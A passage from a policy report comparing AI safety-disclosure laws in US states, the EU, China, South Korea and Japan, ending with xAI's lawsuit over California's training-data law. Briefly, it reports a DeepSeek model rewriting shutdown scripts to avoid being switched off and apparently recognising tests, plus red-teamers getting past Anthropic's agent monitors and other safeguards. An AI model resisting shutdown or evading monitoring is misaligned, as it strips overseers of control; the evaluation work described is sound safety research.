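OpenAI covered most of the list, which supports the legislature's finding. But the list is a poor measure of how demanding a framework is. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. A framework could therefore address every topic on the list and still leave out disasters that the law is meant to cover.

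### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her approval, which mentions a new state office to receive incident reports. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the amendments also brought the act closer to SB 53. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

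Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the other two laws. The table compares SB 53, the amended RAISE Act as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

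| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, except for academic research at New York universities | The same as California |
| What developers publish | Framework and transparency reports | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same as California, plus audit reports |
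| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
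| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

New York's law may change the most after it takes effect. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

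New York and Illinois will also keep public lists of the large developers that have filed with the state. To file, a company must identify its major owners, name contact people, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without filing can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The lists should at least make it easier to see which companies accept that the laws apply to them.

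Illinois differs most from the other two states in requiring audits. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial stake in the company and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It must report on whether the company has substantially followed the rules, including its own framework, and on how well the company's internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

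The auditor would catch a company that claimed to have run tests it never ran, which is hard for an outsider to detect from a system card. But the audit will not necessarily show whether a model is safe, because the auditor could find that a company complied if it set a weak threshold and kept to it.

### What the bills lost on the way

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The bill no longer had this requirement after the amendments of September 5, which, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), gave the transparency act its name.

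Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favourable view. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and credits the approach with giving public bodies the power to check companies' claims. The text of the law gives more support to the critics, because it provides for penalties and reports but creates no programme of inspections or tests. The state can still investigate, and California's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026, but only when it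 has a reason to suspect something.

The Carnegie study argues that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One proposal, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Unlike the audits in Illinois, certification would have been voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could have avoided it.

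New York's bill was cut back even more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. In May 2026, state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add third-party verification. The bill was in committee, according to a page by Smith Moses (2026).

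In both states, governors accepted disclosure requirements after rejecting direct limits on releasing models or negotiating them away. This suggests that disclosure was the measure politicians and companies could most easily agree on, perhaps because it required the least change.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters mostly argue that disclosure suits a technology that lawmakers do not yet understand well. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and leaving room for experiments. Both organisations favour free markets and are usually wary of regulation.

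Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* emphasises accountability, describing SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something outsiders can monitor and the state can enforce. At the signing of the Illinois bill, its state House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. He argued that government had built safeguards for each technology so that people could trust it, rather than banning it or leaving it alone.

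Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without common rules, developers could cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic also had an interest in the law, because it already published most of what the bill required and could expect the law to burden some rivals more.

Many companies and trade associations objected to separate state rules. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they followed the EU's Code of Practice or had testing agreements with the federal government. SB 53 adopts only a small part of this idea by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict. Trade groups also complained that the bill singled out large developers even though a smaller company could build a dangerous model. Newsom had made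 a similar objection to SB 1047.

These objections mostly concern who should make the rules and which companies they should cover. Few reject the idea that a leading developer should publish its safety practices. Zimmermann and colleagues' reasoning implies that such disputes damage a norm less than an attack on its core does. But companies that lobby lawmakers have good reason to choose arguments that sound reasonable, so their private views may be less favourable.

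### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override, or pre-empt, all three laws. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed attempts to pre-empt state AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption then tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

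In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remain in place unless a court or Congress acts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In March 2026 the White House released a policy framework for replacing state AI rules with a national standard it considered minimally burdensome. According to Hayden, the administration cited the RAISE Act as an example of the state laws it wanted to displace.

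As of August, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the federal government might still challenge or pre-empt some state laws, and it was unclear whether provisions for accepting federal rules would protect them. Illinois has the broadest such provision. It would let a developer satisfy the whole act by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also required independent audits. Trump's opposition to federal legislation on frontier safety makes a national disclosure law less likely in the short term.

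The states' approach is spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Three states are far fewer than the one-third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point, but California matters more than most because so many leading developers are based there.

A few states may also be enough to set a national standard in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Companies can hardly limit published documents to one state, since a framework or audit report put online for Illinois can also be read in Texas.

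## Disclosure duties in China, South Korea and Japan

China, South Korea and Japan have different disclosure rules from California, although people there can also read the safety frameworks that companies publish for California. In China, a company must submit a safety assessment to the state before it offers a chatbot to the public. South Korea's law mainly requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, and Japan's law creates no specific disclosure duty. None of the three countries requires developers to publish the results of safety tests, so developers there that publish them do more than their country's law requires.

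### What a Chinese developer files

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration is the country's internet regulator. The measures tell providers to improve the transparency of their services, without specifying who should learn what. The filing duty is more concrete. It covers services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", as the Library of Congress (2023) translates the phrase, and requires a security assessment and a separate filing about the algorithm. The process has roughly five steps:

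1. The company works out which procedure applies. If it trained its own model, it files in full. If its product only calls a model that another company has filed, it registers the product with the local regulator. Changing a model's weights will probably require a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market.
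2. It checks its training data against National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The October 2023 draft told companies to blacklist any source with more than 5 percent illegal or inappropriate content, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains. Staff also have to check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable.
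3. It tests the model's answers. At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of one set of questions and no more than 5 percent of another.
4. It submits the results. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, lists an application form, the self-assessment, the list of filtered keywords, the test questions and the rules for annotating data.
5. The local office reviews the file before the national regulator does. Shanghai published its own procedure in April 2024, which Mok (2024) summarised in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

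The developer carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that central and local officials also put questions to the model during the review. The developer needs approval before launch, so the filing works much like a licence.

The tests cover more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar to a European regulator. Others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. Because of the limit on refusals, a company cannot pass by having its model decline every political question, so the model has to give acceptable answers.

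### What the public can see

The Cyberspace Administration regularly publishes lists of the services it has accepted, with little more than the name of each service, the company, its location and the filing date. By the end of 2024 the register contained 302 services, 238 of them added that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

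A reader can therefore find out that a service passed, but not by how much, because the state keeps the self-assessment and test materials. A published keyword list would show exactly what the filter censors. It would also help people get around the filter, so the regulator has a practical reason to keep some of these materials secret.

AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* notes that China's registration system generally doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

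State-linked testers also withhold companies' results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes its tests of 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, but the institute anonymised most of the results. Customers can't use the anonymised results to choose a safer model, and a company with a poor score avoids public criticism.

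China has continued to add filing duties. Since July 2026, platforms hosting companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users have had to submit a security assessment to their local regulator. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all stopped letting users create such chatbots before the deadline. Disclosure to a regulator can evidently change what companies offer, though these companies may have feared the regulator's control over content more than the paperwork.

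### The 2025 labelling rules

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and apply to AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Where content could mislead people, the provider must add a visible or audible label. It must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata identifying the content as AI-generated and giving the provider's name or code. Platforms have to check uploads for these hidden labels and warn viewers. If they find no label but detect signs of AI, they mark the content as suspected AI output.

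The regulator has enforced these rules. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a news digest, lists penalties over labelling for the ByteDance apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina.

A label gives people information about a particular picture or text, but not about how the developer trained or tested the model. The authorities can also use the hidden label to trace content back to the service that produced it.

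### What Chinese developers publish by choice

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model. Nine models, or 1.1 percent of all those reviewed, had such a result available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

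The figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the count starts in 2021, before system cards were common anywhere, and a developer may release several sizes of a model without testing each one separately. They also don't include an equivalent count for American companies. Still, if the nine companies had published results for only their main models, the total should have been well above 31 after nearly six years. Companies may have run tests privately, and the filing rules require many of them to test, which makes the lack of published results more striking.

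Chinese developers differ in how much safety testing they publish. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, gives the amount of training data and many capability scores but no tests of dangerous capabilities. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, published shortly after the model in July 2025, includes the results of automated attacks on K2 and on rival Chinese models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation that September in a *Nature* paper, having added details about safety in response to the journal's peer reviewers.

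DeepSeek went further in 2026 by commissioning an outside assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) states that DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the findings and agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI tested the model on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and found it less dangerous than the leading models in all five areas. The report also includes unfavourable results. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In tests without external guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off.

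The shutdown figure is uncertain because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised this kind of test. The testers used only the customer interface, so they could not examine the training. The assessment came out in late November, although the model appears to have been released in mid-August, judging by its version number. Still, no Chinese law required DeepSeek to publish such findings, and by the costly-compliance test this is the best evidence from China that a developer felt it ought to disclose.

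Another possible sign is Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts this among the most significant safety moves by a Chinese developer so far. However, a company can stage a release without publishing what it learned at each stage.

Despite these exceptions, Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators concentrate on information security and content, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). A lab that takes this approach considers its work finished once the regulator accepts its filing. Western developers do not always do better. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI and Mistral the same failing grade as DeepSeek.

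### Open weights and disclosure

Chinese developers can argue that they are more open than their American rivals because they let anyone download their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and source code. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models that other developers had built from Alibaba's Qwen family.

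Published weights let outsiders discover things that the developer of a closed model could hide. A researcher can run the model without the company watching, remove its safeguards and keep a copy that the company cannot later alter. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, was able to compare its own tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with the developer's reported results.

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which books the developer copied, what it filtered out or which dangerous abilities it found before release. An outsider who wants to know about the risks has to pay for new tests. Nobody could have learned from DeepSeek's weights whether the company had tested if the model would help with biological weapons.

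Publishing a model's weights can also make disclosure more important. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through an interface that had them. It tried to avoid shutdown in 40 percent of cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. People who download the model get it without those guardrails, and DeepSeek can't withdraw it if someone later finds a serious flaw.

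Some developers now wait before publishing model weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own interface and promised to release the weights by November 4, 2026 (Willison, 2026). A delay like this gives outsiders time to test a model before its release becomes irreversible, if the developer lets them and publishes what they find.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 31, a company that offers a generative AI service must tell users in advance that the service uses AI, and must label the output. It must be especially clear about realistic fake images, sound or video. Companies must also tell users about high-impact AI, meaning systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending that can seriously affect people's lives or rights.

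Article 32 is closer to the American and European rules for frontier models. It applies to developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry but do not have to publish them.

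Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service sales of at least 10 billion won in the country, or at least a million daily users there. The representative submits the company's safety results to the government. 문 (2026) reports in *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"* that the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That would be trivial for a company the size of OpenAI. 문 also reports that the government has suspended both fines and investigations for at least a year.

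The labelling duty covers companies that build AI or offer services with it, but not people who only use it. A lawyer quoted by 문 said that a game studio using an AI tool internally to draw backgrounds probably has no duty to label them, but that a studio whose players can talk to an AI character does have a labelling duty. The lawyer thought a general notice on the loading screen would be enough and labelling every screenshot would be excessive.

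Many companies are still unsure what the law requires. By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about the transparency duty, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The number of questions suggests that companies take the duty seriously even without fines, although companies preparing for future penalties would ask the same questions.

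### Why Japan relies on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and use. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI, but the law does not list documents for them to produce and contains no penalties. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can then give companies guidance and advice. It also issues guidelines in line with international norms.

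The government had two main reasons for this approach. It saw Japan falling behind in AI investment and use and worried that strict rules would make this worse. It also thought that existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime already covered many harms, and that voluntary guidelines could change as quickly as the technology.

Cooperation can work if companies value good relations with the government, and a company may talk more freely when it does not fear a fine. But officials have little recourse if a developer sends them only favorable information. The European Commission, by contrast, could send formal requests when OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little. Japan led the creation of the G7's Hiroshima code, yet SoftBank, one of the country's largest technology companies, has let its voluntary reports under the code lapse.

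### Similar rules, different aims

An authority receives safety information in four of the five jurisdictions below, but only California places a general duty on the largest developers to publish it, with New York and Illinois to follow.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the main safety duty | What the authority receives | What developers must publish about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Framework and full model report, under the Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
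| California | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Summaries of risks from internal use | Framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Self-assessment and test materials, before launch | Nothing |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | Nothing |
| Japan | No specific trigger | What companies agree to share | Nothing |

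Labelling has spread further than the publication of safety tests. The EU, China and South Korea all require labels on some AI-generated content, and Korean experts use the European rules to judge their own. 김 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"*, reports calls for South Korea to follow the EU in specifying who is responsible at each stage and who is exempt. The demand for labelling meets Jurkovich's requirements for a norm better than most demands for transparency do, because it specifies an actor (a company that offers generative AI) and an action (telling people when content is artificial).

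Even so, governments can adopt the same rule for different reasons. China's filing duty depends on a service's influence over public opinion, so a weak chatbot with a large audience has to file, while a powerful model in a private laboratory does not. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. The organisation campaigns against Chinese censorship, but the regulator's own tests support this finding.

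China's disclosure rules do more than support content control. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited the country's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting with giving its companies stronger basic accountability in some areas than Western companies have. Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the dangers that Western safety frameworks focus on. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology. If the filing requirements come to cover these risks, the Chinese state will learn more about them, but the public will not unless the results are made public.

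DeepSeek may have commissioned its outside assessment partly because of European law, which also binds foreign developers. The assessment's title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and its five areas closely match the European Commission's examples. The AI Office had also invited Concordia AI to a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. DeepSeek may have wanted to satisfy European regulators and customers, or it may have come to believe that a leading developer owes the public such a report. It would help distinguish these motives to see whether DeepSeek commissions another assessment for a model with worse results.

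## Who receives the information and what may be withheld

Under the AI disclosure laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, companies will tell the authorities a good deal that they don't have to tell the public. The table shows who is entitled to what information once all these laws are in force. Several of the EU entries come from the Code of Practice, so they apply only to companies that signed it.

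| Information | The public | The regulator | Government testing institutes | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states; summaries in the EU where needed | EU, in full | No duty | No duty |
| Results of risk tests | Summaries in all three states; summaries in the EU where needed | EU, in a full report | No duty | EU, on the model's capabilities and limits |
| Training data | Summaries in the EU and California | EU, in more detail on request | No duty | EU, general facts only |
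| Internal use | Only the general approach, in the states' frameworks | All four | No duty | No duty |
| Incidents | No duty | All four | No duty | No duty |
| Access to the model | No duty | EU, on demand | No duty | No duty |

The three states require companies to publish their general plans for preventing a catastrophe but let them report specific incidents to officials in confidence. Companies' assessments of the risks from their own use of their models are also confidential. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers will send summaries of these assessments to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, much as California's developers send theirs to the Office of Emergency Services.

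State officials learn little more about a model's risk tests than the public does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California require identical transparency reports. Neither state requires large developers to submit the full results behind their published summaries. According to MultiState, New York's original bill would have let the Attorney General see each company's unredacted safety protocol. Under the final act, companies report to a new state office instead.

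The EU's AI Office learns much more than the public does. It can also demand access to the model itself, a power that none of the three state laws creates.

Training data is an exception to this pattern. Companies guard it closely, yet both the EU and California require a public summary. Making the summary public makes sense because authors, artists and customers want the information and couldn't use a file that only officials can read.

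Government testing institutes have no rights under any of these laws. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test unreleased models only because companies let them. Business customers have specific rights only in the EU. Elsewhere they depend on their contracts and on what companies publish.

### The case for confidential reports

Some information would be dangerous to publish, such as the name of the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into. A regulator could use the name to check OpenAI's claim with the browser's manufacturer, but an attacker could use it to look for the same flaws. Confidentiality is the better choice until the manufacturer has fixed the flaws, after which OpenAI could safely publish the name.

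Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold some items than others. They are a strong reason to withhold the share of computing power that a company spends on models it uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, warns that this figure could reveal a company's research strategy, and that rivals might speed up their own work if they saw it rise. A regulator that received the exact figure in confidence could track how fast the company is automating its research without prompting rivals to speed up.

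Companies may also be more candid in private, and they may look for fewer weaknesses if they have to publish every one they find. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

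However, none of these testers could fine the companies. If a report goes to a state agency that can pass it to a prosecutor, the company's lawyers will probably draft it with a lawsuit in mind. The argument that confidentiality encourages candor therefore supports giving independent testers confidential access more than it supports sending confidential reports to an enforcer.

### The case for publication

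Publication lets many more people look for mistakes. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train popular image generators, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The organisation behind the dataset took it offline. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, cites Thiel's research in a court brief defending California's training-data law. An official with a confidential list of dataset names would probably not have searched through billions of images. But Thiel needed the dataset as well as its name, so publishing a name helps most when outsiders can also get the data.

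Regulators may have too few staff to read what they receive, or may grow too close to the companies they oversee (regulatory capture). Summaries of risks from internal use are especially exposed to both problems. In California, companies send them to Cal OES, an agency whose main job is responding to disasters, through a portal that its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if officials never opened the summaries, or accepted poor ones to stay on good terms with a company. There is no evidence that this has happened. Still, California could at least show whether companies are filing, without revealing any secrets, by publishing which ones had filed and when.

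Citizens should also be able to judge some matters for themselves, most clearly safety frameworks. A specialist can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk a company may impose on everyone else is a political question. The states' approach is better than the EU's here because the Code lets companies withhold most or all of a framework from the public.

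The argument is weaker for detailed test results. Few citizens could judge whether a score on a virology test is alarming, so they depend on experts to interpret the results. Those experts don't have to be officials, though, and publishing the results lets people choose whose interpretation to trust.

### What companies and officials may withhold

Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

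The company decides what to redact without needing an official's prior approval. It must explain its redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing. But SB 53 requires only a summary of risk assessments, and a company can leave an awkward result out of the summary without redacting anything. It then doesn't have to explain the omission, and readers can't tell that anything is missing.

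The auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 will be a check on redactions, since they can see unredacted material. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says that companies must send the redacted version of the audit report to the state agency and the Attorney General. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a duty to give both offices a copy on request. If that copy is also redacted, the auditor may be the only outsider who routinely sees the unredacted material.

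Californians can normally request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts from these requests incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. A journalist therefore cannot use a records request to find out what a company told the state about its unreleased models.

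Under SB 53, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The law doesn't list other states, foreign regulators or independent researchers as recipients, or internal-use summaries among the documents that may be shared. It neither expressly forbids nor clearly permits California to send such a summary to the AI Office in Brussels.

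New York's officials have somewhat more freedom. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the state also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests, but its new office may decide whether to consider trade secrets and security when it passes reports on. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report of its findings, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's annual report, which starts in 2027, covers only anonymised and combined incident information.

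In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with security interests and investigations. Authorities may ask only for strictly necessary information, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The same rules cover the documentation that providers of general-purpose models hand over.

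Article 78 allows some disclosure. It adopts an exception from EU trade-secrets law that covers, for instance, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities can warn the public and exchange information with each other. They can also share confidential material with regulators in non-EU countries that have agreed to protect it. Until such agreements exist, a company could give the AI Office and an American regulator conflicting information, and neither would be likely to notice.

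### California's training-data law

Companies have fought hardest over information that a law requires them to publish. The main court case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the twelve topics that the summary must cover. They fall roughly into four groups:

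- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Content: the number and types of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or combined information about consumers.
- Preparation: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.
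- Dates: when the developer collected the data and when it first used it.

AB 2013 reaches many more companies than SB 53 does. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models. It covers free systems, systems released as far back as 2022, and substantial modifications of existing systems. The exemptions are for systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and for defence systems available only to the federal government.

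The law contains no penalty of its own. A state legislative committee expected California to enforce it under the Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so. A company that publishes nothing therefore takes some risk, but it is less clear how much detail a company must publish to be safe.

The first summaries were very general. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary lists similar categories, including public internet data and material from third parties. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular drawing may learn where to start looking, but the law does not require companies to list individual works. The two summaries would also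 be little help to a customer choosing between ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The EU's template does require providers to name the domains from which they scraped the most data.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published its limited summary the next day. It asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued.

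xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bases its trade-secret argument on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. xAI first claims that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, because they are valuable to rivals and it works hard to hide them. It points to confidentiality agreements and to limits on which employees can see the data and for how long. A trade secret is worth something only while its owner can keep others out, so publication would destroy it. California offers no compensation, and xAI concludes that the law takes its property illegally.

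xAI gives legal data as an example. Most developers might train a model on material from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source could have an advantage. Once it named the source, its rivals would get the same data.

This is plausible for an unusual source, but less plausible for a general statement that a company uses public web pages. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge, Jesus Bernal, accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data.

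xAI relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which only partly helps it. The Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but it rejected Monsanto's claim over pesticide data that the company had submitted after a 1978 law made clear that the government might disclose such data. By that reasoning, xAI has a better case for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before Newsom signed AB 2013, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released afterwards.

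xAI's free-speech argument is that California is forcing it to speak. Courts are most suspicious of laws that dictate what someone must say. Under strict scrutiny, the toughest test, the state has to show a compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it. xAI argues that AB 2013 would fail any test, since customers care about how well a model performs and only competitors could make use of technical details about its data.

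Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give people information about a product they might use. He therefore applied an easier test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He wrote in the order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. For example, someone thinking of using a model for medical questions might want to know whether it had learned from medical data.

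Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026, but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech. He said further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded too much. He also accepted that xAI had a right to sue, since the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. In response to xAI's argument that the law was too vague, he noted that the company used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

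On appeal, California argues that the summaries are factual information about a product and should face an even more lenient test. It also argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers do not have to hand over their datasets or source code. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* adds that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers, because a few companies control what the public knows about systems that increasingly shape what people read.

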